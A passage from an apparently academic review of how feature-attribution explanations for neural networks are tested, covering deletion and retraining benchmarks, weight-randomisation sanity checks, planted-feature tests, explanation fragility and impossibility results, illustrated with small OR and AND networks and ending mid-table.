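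Faithfulness correlation is a weaker test. It removes random sets of features, all the same size, and correlates the predicted drops in the classifier's output with the observed drops, so scores that are all twice as large as they should be still pass.

### Criteria that reverse each other

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations. Their example has four on-off features, all on, and a class score of 20. Turning off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scoring features as R.

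| Attribution | R | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best under each criterion. The first attribution exactly matches the drops in the network's score when single features are removed, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. The example doesn't depend on an unusual network, since adding a feature never lowers this network's score.

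To explain such reversals, Shanklin and colleagues describe a criterion as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to aggregate the assessments into one number. Eight published criteria fit this scheme. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for instance, both assess the drop in score, but comprehensiveness measures it for one deleted set, while AOPC averages it over a series of growing sets. Infidelity penalizes the squared gap between predicted and observed drops.

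Shanklin and colleagues conclude that looking for the one correct criterion is a mistake, because an attribution can be read as several different claims. A high score for $x_1$ could mean that the prediction needs $x_1$, that $x_1$ is enough for the prediction, or that removing $x_1$ will lower the classifier's output by a certain amount. Which meaning is right depends on how the explanation will be used, and they work this out for the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

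This is persuasive for the OR and AND results, where each test correctly measures a different thing, but it doesn't cover a test that fails to measure what it is supposed to. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value legitimately changes what the test measures or introduces error, and for images it often introduces error.

### When the altered input is the problem

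The altered inputs in these tests are often unlike the training data, so a drop in the classifier's score may not mean that the change removed evidence for the class. To measure how much this matters, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on over 15 attribution methods for an ImageNet classifier, with replacements that included zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so someone could choose a replacement that makes their preferred method rank first.

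They also proved that the problem exists for linear models, which don't behave strangely on altered inputs. For example, take a model with output $2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.1, 0.9). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.2, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first. But adding the same random noise to either feature changes the output twice as much for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, so the best ranking then puts $x_1$ first. For linear models, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal when features are set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when noise is added.

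Insertion gave much steadier rankings than deletion, but this may be because its rankings all measure how quickly the image looks normal again. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so any ranking that quickly makes it look normal scores well. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones.

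A medical benchmark shows how a bad replacement can hide the differences between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which excludes the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the rankings, where lower is better.

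| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method is about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With attention masking, the best methods are far better than random. Poolpol and colleagues blame off-distribution artefacts and say that fixed-intensity replacement in general makes methods look like random masking. Their results for white patches don't support this general claim, since Grad-CAM is clearly better than random there. The black and white values they used were both outside the range of real scans, so being out of range can't be the whole explanation.

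Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie under attention masking, but Grad-CAM does better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621) and Gradient Attention Rollout does better over the first 30% of removals. Part of their lead over other methods comes from computing maps for a single class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than plain attention maps. A fair benchmark should therefore not mix class-specific maps with maps that aren't specific to a class. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models, but this doesn't affect the lesson about replacements.

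The way patches are restored also affects the network's response. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) divides the response to such changes into evidence, contradiction and fragility. On the image dataset ImageNet-9, revealing patches in nested groups raised the total response by about 80%, but most of the increase was contradiction and fragility. A benchmark that reports only the total would count the whole increase as evidence.

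### Removing and retraining

If the network has never seen images with gaps, one remedy is to train it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the highest-scoring share of pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information. On artificial data, accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed, at which point the removals reached the informative ones.

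An important drawback of ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one whose prediction we wanted to explain. In the two-input data from the first section, any one feature determines the class, so a new network trained without $x_1$ can still reach 100% accuracy, even though the original AND network needs $x_1$. ROAR thus comes close to testing strong relevance in Kohavi and John's sense, which is a property of the data. The 2018 paper describes a version of this problem, in which accuracy might not fall until every feature in a redundant group has been removed.

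The gaps themselves can also reveal the class. If an attribution method always picks the top left corner for cats and the bottom right for dogs, the new network can tell the classes apart by where the gap is. Its accuracy then doesn't fall, even if the original network used only those corners. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022.

ROAR also favours smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that, for Integrated Gradients and two other methods, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better, and the paper's own method matched it once its heatmaps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps both in ROAR and in ROAD, a later test that uses more natural replacements. This is probably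 because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. A speckled map removes scattered pixels, which the new network can infer from their neighbours, while a smooth map removes whole regions. A poor ROAR result for Integrated Gradients may therefore reflect the texture of its maps more than their accuracy.

These tests can also require a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, for a total of 120 training runs, and had to leave out ImageNet because of the computation required.

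### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also trains the network on inputs with missing parts, but chooses those parts at random instead of by attribution scores. It fine-tunes one copy of the network, removing up to a fraction β of each input. Random masks can't reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every attribution method.

The test then deletes a random portion of the top-scoring features, up to the fraction β, and measures how much accuracy falls. A second version deletes from the low-scoring features instead, which should change accuracy little if the attribution is faithful.

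To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues needed attributions with a known order of quality. They added increasing amounts of noise to the scores of an established method, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. The table gives the rank correlation between this order and the results of deleting top-scoring features. A correlation of −1 means that a test recovered the order perfectly, and +1 means that it produced the exact reverse order. R-Fidelity uses the same partial random deletion without fine-tuning.

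| Data and starting method | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain deletion and ROAR both scored noise higher than the original explanation. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's failures to leaked information and possibly to retraining that didn't converge. In three of the four rows, random partial deletion was enough without fine-tuning, which made a difference only in the hardest case.

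Plain deletion sometimes works. When the tests removed low-scoring features first, all four recovered the order perfectly on these image datasets. Plain deletion also got the order right on film reviews with an LSTM, an older kind of text network. On sensor data from boilers, however, only F-Fidelity came close when removing low-scoring features. Its correlation was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.22 for plain deletion.

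These results are good evidence that F-Fidelity can tell a decent explanation from a degraded one, but weaker evidence that it can rank two different methods, which is what people want from a benchmark. The known order also depends on the starting explanation being good, and the test runs on a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, which may use features differently from the original.

The cap also limits what the test can detect. If the test may delete only one feature of the OR network at a time, the drop is never more than 0.1, so the test doesn't reveal the joint importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$. A capped test also can't show that a small set of features is enough on its own, because that requires deleting nearly everything else.

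### Realistic replacements

A tester can also leave the network unchanged and fill the deleted regions with plausible content. Picard and colleagues object to this method, using the well-known example of a network that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow highest, so the test deletes it first, but a generative model fills the gap with more snow based on the rest of the picture. When the dog is deleted, the model replaces it with snow too. The picture always contains the evidence the network uses, so the correct attribution gets a poor result.

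In the two-input data, which are an extreme case, if we replace removed features with values that fit the remaining ones, the AND score stays at 0.8 until all three features are removed, regardless of order. Every ranking therefore gets the same deletion area, even one that starts with the unused $x_3$.

Picard and colleagues found that the standard replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. They instead search for an image that drives the input of the network's last layer to zero, so that the network receives no information from it, and use that image to fill the gaps. This gave a better balance between removing information and avoiding strange images. But the image differs from network to network, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one, so networks become harder to compare.

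### Models that accept masks

Some language models offer a cleaner solution because they already train on masked text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned one such model, RoBERTa, with random tokens masked. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer off-distribution. Unlike in F-Fidelity, the fine-tuned model can be the one people use, so the scores can be tested directly on that model.

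*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds the same property into training from the start. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing masked tokens, so it has a learned representation of "no information at this position". A token's score is the drop in the output's logit when the mask replaces that token. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

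Madsen and colleagues split faithfulness into two conditions, which are useful for judging all of these tests. Agreement means the scores predict the effects of a change, and validity means the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Infidelity tests agreement, while off-distribution replacements violate validity. Masked training ensures validity but not agreement for larger changes. A token's score in Steerling-8B is still an occlusion score, so it can miss repeated words.

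Scores from different methods are also hard to compare in language models because some tests delete more information for some methods than for others, depending on how widely each method spreads its scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out this problem and corrects the results for the expected loss of information. The corrected curves also show whether a method finds a compact set of features that is enough for the output or a broad set that the output depends on, the same contrast as between the OR and AND networks.

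### Scores for features inside a language model

The same kind of test can apply to features inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a list of features. Theirs rewrote the activations of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, as 32,768 features. Few of these features are active at once, and many correspond to ideas a person can recognize.

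Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probes. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

The size of a feature's SHAP value correlated only weakly with the size of its effect. The rank correlations were 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a probe with one hidden layer, both unlikely to be chance. The correlations for the direction of the effect were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. For the probe with one hidden layer, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

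The weak correlation may only show that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently, not that SHAP is at fault, because SHAP explained the probe while the effects came from GPT-2. Errors in computing the SHAP values can't explain the weak correlation, since these values are exact for a linear probe.

Averaging the SHAP values over 2,000 reviews also removed most of their information about direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value equals its weight times the difference between its mean activation in those reviews and its mean activation in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. The raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with direction was 0.41.

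Scores for single reviews partly indicated the direction of a feature's effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off in 100 reviews and, counting only active features, found average correlations with direction of 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes. The correlations for averaged scores were clearly negative. A correlation of 0.14 is still far too low for the sign of one feature's score to reliably predict what GPT-2 will do.

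They also edited sentences so that the source of the change was known. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the scores separated the features that had changed from the others with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. Another likely reason is that SHAP gives little credit to features near their background values, and a deleted word's features become inactive, which is close to their usual background value.

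### Matching the test to the claim

The table pairs common claims with the test that bears on each.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The prediction depends on these features | Comprehensiveness or deletion |
| These features are enough for the prediction | Sufficiency or insertion |
| The other features hardly matter | Change only the low-scoring features |
| The scores predict how far the output moves | Infidelity, for a stated set of changes |
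| Removing these features changes the class | Find the smallest removal that changes it |
| These features hold information about the label that the rest lack | ROAR |

Every test should include a random ranking for comparison. Without one, nobody would have noticed that black patches made every method look alike on the breast scans. A single replacement can mislead in this way, so it is sensible to use at least two, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does. If the network accepts masks, masking is better than using replacement values.

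A good test result can be misleading if the test leaves some scores unchecked. In the AND network, deleting $x_2$ takes the output to 0, so the Integrated Gradients scores (0, 0.8, 0) get the best possible deletion result. But the test never checks the score of 0 for $x_1$, even though the output depends on $x_1$ just as much as on $x_2$.

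## Tests with a known answer and tests of stability

The tests below change the network's weights or training data, or make a change to the input that is too small to affect the prediction, rather than deleting features. In each case, the tester knows something in advance about what accurate scores should look like.

### Randomising the weights

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where brightness changes sharply. It uses no classifier or training data, so it can't explain a prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that its output looks strikingly like the heatmaps of several attribution methods. People may find such heatmaps convincing because the edges outline the object they expect the network to use.

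Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputed the attribution for the same input. The attribution should change because the randomised network has lost what it learned. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively from last to first, comparing heatmaps at each step. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time. In a related test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

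Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation scores by Grad-CAM scores. The heatmaps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every layer of the network was random.

Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass. The small networks show how this loses information. The OR network is $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Flipping the signs of the three weights around the ReLU gives $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is the AND network. The gradient at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), but Guided Backpropagation gives (1, 0, 0) both times. In the AND network, the value that reaches the ReLU from the output is negative, so the method sets it to zero.

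Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern on its own. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0, and the gradients before and after randomisation are unrelated. Gradient × input scores those pixels 0 both times, so the rank correlation is about 0.98 for the absolute scores but about 0 for the signed scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also trace the similarity to this multiplication, and found that conclusions about images did not transfer directly to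 text. Xie and Al-Moubayed leave unscored features out of all their correlations, because including them would mostly measure agreement about which features to exclude.

A small modification can make a method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the maps for all classes and sets the scores of features that lose this comparison to zero. With this change, gradient × input and LRP both pass. This shows that the new maps depend on the weights, but not that the remaining scores are accurate.

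### Objections to the randomisation test

MNIST images contain only a digit, so heatmaps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, and both may be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what was added, if anything. In a third, they paired two small photographs, only one of which determined the label.

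Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, as plain gradients did. When a picture contained two objects, both methods highlighted the one that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients. Their results show that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but in the small networks it still misses a change of weights that moves the output's dependence from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

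Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the test. One is that noisy maps score very well. Two unrelated noise maps have a similarity near zero, so a method that produces noisy maps looks highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary almost like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

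The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the upper weights are, and an accurate attribution gives it a low score both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues considered a single neuron with random weights and two groups containing the same number of inputs. They proved that if every input in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other, the smaller inputs have at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger ones. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may hardly change the class scores, so an accurate explanation should hardly change either.

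Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat gradient methods on an occlusion test, although Guided Backpropagation did worse on the randomisation test. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Even the yes-or-no result can depend on how the tester measures similarity. *Playing the network backward* uses two measures to compare an image transformer's heatmaps before and after full randomisation: the rank correlation of absolute scores and the similarity of the heatmaps' edges. For both, 0 means no similarity and 1 is the maximum.

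| Method | Rank correlation | Edge similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.86 |

KernelSHAP and LIME look almost independent of the weights when measured by edge similarity. This is probably because both give one score to each superpixel, and the superpixel outlines come from the image, not the network. Individual images are also poor evidence. Across 565 photographs, the images whose gradient maps changed least were mostly different from those whose LRP maps changed least.

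Smooth maps without negative scores can mislead in a similar way. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image classifier with built-in explanations. After randomisation, the explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, where 1 means identical up to scale. But the top tenth of patches before and after had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. RISE maps also had a cosine similarity near 1.

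The small networks show how this can happen for RISE. The OR network's raw RISE scores are (0.9, 0.85, 0.65), and those of a network that outputs only $x_3$ are (0.2, 0.2, 0.4). The cosine similarity between these score vectors is 0.89, although the networks use no feature in common. Subtracting each network's average output from its scores gives (0.25, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2), which have a similarity of 0.

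*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports another disagreement between similarity measures, for its method SplitLRP. After the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised, edge similarity and rank correlation stayed near 1, while SSIM, which compares images patch by patch, was about 0.5. A tester should therefore use more than one measure, including comparisons of the signed scores and of the overlap among top features.

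### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two replacements for MPRT. Smooth MPRT randomises from the first layer upwards and averages explanations over 50 noisy copies of each input before comparing them. Averaging made gradient methods look worse, as expected if the noise objection is right. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to explain little of it.

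Efficient MPRT doesn't compare maps at all. It measures the complexity ξ of an explanation, defined as the entropy of a histogram of its scores, and computes how much this rises after full randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the original explanation and ê the one from the randomised network. A positive result means that the scores became more disordered. This test ranks Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. However, it can miss changes because a histogram doesn't record which feature has which score. The gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have the same entropy, so the test detects no change when all relevance moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

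All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no check. In a separate experiment, they measured how reliable the tests themselves are. One of the revised tests was more reliable than the original in all 16 comparisons, but the highest reliability was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. In some settings, the revised test ranked random scores above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP.

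### Planting the answer

To test whether scores are correct, and not just whether they depend on the network's weights, the tester needs a prediction whose relevant features are already known. Estimates of Shapley values can be compared with the exact values. For attribution methods in general, the tester can plant a feature that the network has to use.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues described an early test with a known answer in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022). They reassigned the labels of existing datasets so that the original content no longer predicted them, then added a feature that predicted the new labels. A network that classifies this data accurately must use the added feature.

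How much a test with a known answer proves depends on the network's accuracy. Suppose a coin toss determines each image's label, and every image with label 1 gets a mark in one corner. On images where adding or removing the mark wouldn't change the prediction, the network is right half the time. If it is right on 95% of all test images, the mark must determine the prediction on at least 90% of them. On the remaining images, up to 10% of the total, a low score for the mark may be correct.

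*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features and three classes, built so that the correct answer is known. In two of its datasets, only five features affect the label and the other 15 are noise. The networks reached test accuracies of 92.1% and 85.1%, and each method explains the same saved network. The benchmark also defines a correct score for every feature. For nonlinear data, this score is the gradient of the true rule times the input, rescaled.

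That definition partly determines which methods do well. If the true rule were the AND function, the correct scores at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) would be (0, 1, 0). Gradient × input would match them exactly, and the Shapley values, (½, ½, 0) after rescaling, would count as wrong. Testing whether scores separate informative features from noise is fairer, because it doesn't assume one way of dividing the credit.

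The OR and AND networks can serve as a small benchmark of this fairer kind, since both use $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $x_3$. The table shows the number of nonzero scores at the usual input, with the same settings as the earlier comparison of methods.

| Method | Used features found, out of 4 | Unused features credited, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, LIME, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 4 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, Expected Gradients | 4 | 0 |
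| Oscillations, formal feature attribution | 4 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 0 |
| Range relevance, EVA | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 4 | 2 |

A method can miss a feature without being wrong. The planted answer for the OR network is that it uses $x_2$, which is true of the network as a whole. Occlusion gives $x_2$ a score of zero, which is the correct result for one change at one input. A benchmark of this kind is fair only to methods that users would rely on to find every feature a network uses.

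### Does the network use the planted feature?

A trained network may not follow the planted rule. *ShapBPT* (2026) points out that it may recognise an object from one detail or a weak correlation. An accurate attribution then looks wrong because it highlights only that detail. Missing content is also a problem because gradient × input gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the network does with them, and in Yona and Greenfeld's first task the evidence for a deletion is an empty lower half.

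One solution is to do without a trained network. *ShapBPT* repeats its main experiment with a formula in place of the classifier:

$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

G contains the pixels of the object, so the output is the share of the object that is present. The correct score is 1/|G| for each object pixel and 0 for each background pixel. On 574 photographs, with the same number of calls, dividing the image into regions that follow its content gave better scores than the method's other way of dividing it. But the formula contains no interactions, so its occlusion and Shapley values are identical. The experiment tests how well a method finds an outline with a limited number of calls, and can't show how the method handles redundant features.

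*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) simulates data with 100 to 1,000 features and uses the simulation's true equations in place of a fitted model, so any errors come from the attribution method and not from poor fitting. It treats the effect of changing a feature in the simulated world as the correct answer, which suits causal questions about that world better than questions about how a network uses its inputs.

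A tester can keep the trained network and check its behaviour directly. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) adds irrelevant material to the inputs of language models and tests whether its method, FeatureSHAP, gives this material low scores. Some additions are random, and others resemble genuine parts of the input. The realistic additions are a harder test, but they may influence the model, in which case a high score is correct. Comparing the model's output with and without an addition would show whether the addition influenced it.

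Xie and Al-Moubayed inserted sentiment words into sentences and, before judging any attribution method, measured whether the insertion moved GPT-2's output in the expected direction. They then switched off each candidate feature inside the model to see how much of the shift it had caused. The second step is especially useful because the test then relies on a measured effect on the model rather than on what the experimenter intended.

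### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pairs of nearly identical images that get the same prediction but very different explanations. With φ(x) as the attribution and D as a measure of difference, they solved

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ and the same predicted class.}$$

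One version of the attack lowers the scores of the top pixels, another moves the heatmap's centre of mass, and the third concentrates relevance in a chosen region. Each version takes up to 300 small steps. In one photograph, the attack moved the relevance from a truck to a cloud above it, while the prediction remained "trailer truck".

Random noise alone can change which pixels are scored as most relevant. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel of 512 photographs by 8 brightness levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from plain gradients, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

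Such changes can accurately reflect the network's behavior. If we lower $x_1$ in the OR network from 0.9 to 0.84 and raise $x_2$ from 0.8 to 0.86, the output moves only from 0.9 to 0.86. But the gradient changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), because $x_2$ is now the larger feature and determines the output. Both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise attribute the changes to the network's fragility rather than a fault in the methods.

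A tester can tell the two causes apart by deleting the top-ranked features at both inputs. In the OR network, deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.1 before the change and has no effect after it, which confirms that the network's dependence on its features changed. If the effects of deletion stay the same while the scores change, the method is the more likely cause.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility through curvature. A small change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a network with one unit, $s = g(w \cdot x)$, every derivative changes by the same proportion, $(w\cdot\delta)\,g''/g'$. When each pixel moves in the direction of its weight, the movements add up, so images with more pixels are easier to attack. The one-unit case can't explain a change in ranking, because its gradient stays proportional to w. For the ranking to change,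 one part of the network has to take over from another, as $x_2$ does from $x_1$.

Stability alone is not a sign of quality. *Playing the network backward* added small random noise to 200 images, 50 times each, and measured the average change in the heatmap relative to its size. The table also gives the average class score over the first 20% of a deletion curve. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method on an image transformer | Change under noise | Class score during deletion |
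|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.92 | 8.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.83 | 7.93 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 7.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.32 | 6.12 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 8.06 |

Attention rollout is by far the most stable of these methods, but on deletion it does no better than the plain gradient.

### Defences and guarantees

One defence replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve called Softplus, $\ln(1+e^{\beta a})/\beta$, so that the gradient can't jump. With β = 10, the OR network's gradient in the example above changes from about (0.73, 0.27, 0) to (0.45, 0.55, 0) instead of switching completely. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that smoother networks can also have explanations with lower infidelity. But the smoothed network is a different function, with an output of 0.93 instead of 0.9 at the original input. Unless the smoothed network is the one deployed, the scores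 describe only an approximation of the deployed network. A larger β makes the approximation closer but also makes the gradient change more abruptly.

The interval bounds on gradients described earlier can also certify that no nearby input has a very different gradient. A simpler argument works for scores based on removal. Suppose that small changes to the input can move the class score by at most η, whichever features are present, with absent features at a fixed baseline. An exact Shapley value is an average of differences between two such class scores, so it can't move by more than 2η. The same limit applies to occlusion. In the OR example, η is 0.06, so the limit is 0.12, and the Shapley values change from (0.5, 0.4, 0) to (0.42, 0.44, 0). Gradients have no such limit, because in this example an arbitrarily small step across the line $x_1 = x_2$ can switch them completely. For a large network,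 a verifier's upper limit on η may be too loose to be useful.

### A sequence of tests

Randomisation and stability tests detect different faults, so it makes sense to run both. An edge detector can do well on stability tests even though it fails randomisation tests, and the reverse is true of a map of random noise, which passes randomisation tests but fails stability tests. The table lists tests roughly in order of how much computation they need, and only the last requires training a network.

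| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a function whose computation is known, such as OR or AND | The method misses used features or credits unused ones | That it works on a large trained network |
| Explain the same input again with new random samples | The sampling error is too large | That the scores are accurate |
| Randomise all weights and compare signed scores and top features | The scores come largely from the input or the architecture | That the scores are correct, since noise also passes |
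| Add small random noise and keep the copies with the same prediction | The method or the network is unstable, and deletions at both inputs can suggest which | That a deliberate attack would fail |
| Search for the small change that alters the scores most | A nearby input has the same prediction and a different explanation | That no such input exists, which requires a guarantee |
| Train a network on a planted feature and confirm that it uses the feature | The method misses something the network depends on | That it finds less obvious features in ordinary data |

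## What a user can conclude from a score

Even an exact score is often not enough on its own to predict what the network would do if a feature changed, though readers tend to use it that way. For example, a rejected loan applicant who sees a large score for debt may conclude that paying some of it off would have helped, and a developer who sees a score of zero for a watermark may conclude that the network ignores it.

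### Different behaviour, same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on such predictions for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any network that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.

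The four networks below use only $x_1$, which is 0.9 at the input, and the baseline is 0. Any complete and linear method must then give $x_1$ a score equal to the network's output at 0.9 minus its output at 0.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Score of $x_1$ | Output when $x_1$ rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x_1$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | rises |
| B: $1.25x_1 - 2.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.8)$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | falls |
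| C: $1.125x_1 - 1.125\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.8)$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | stays the same |
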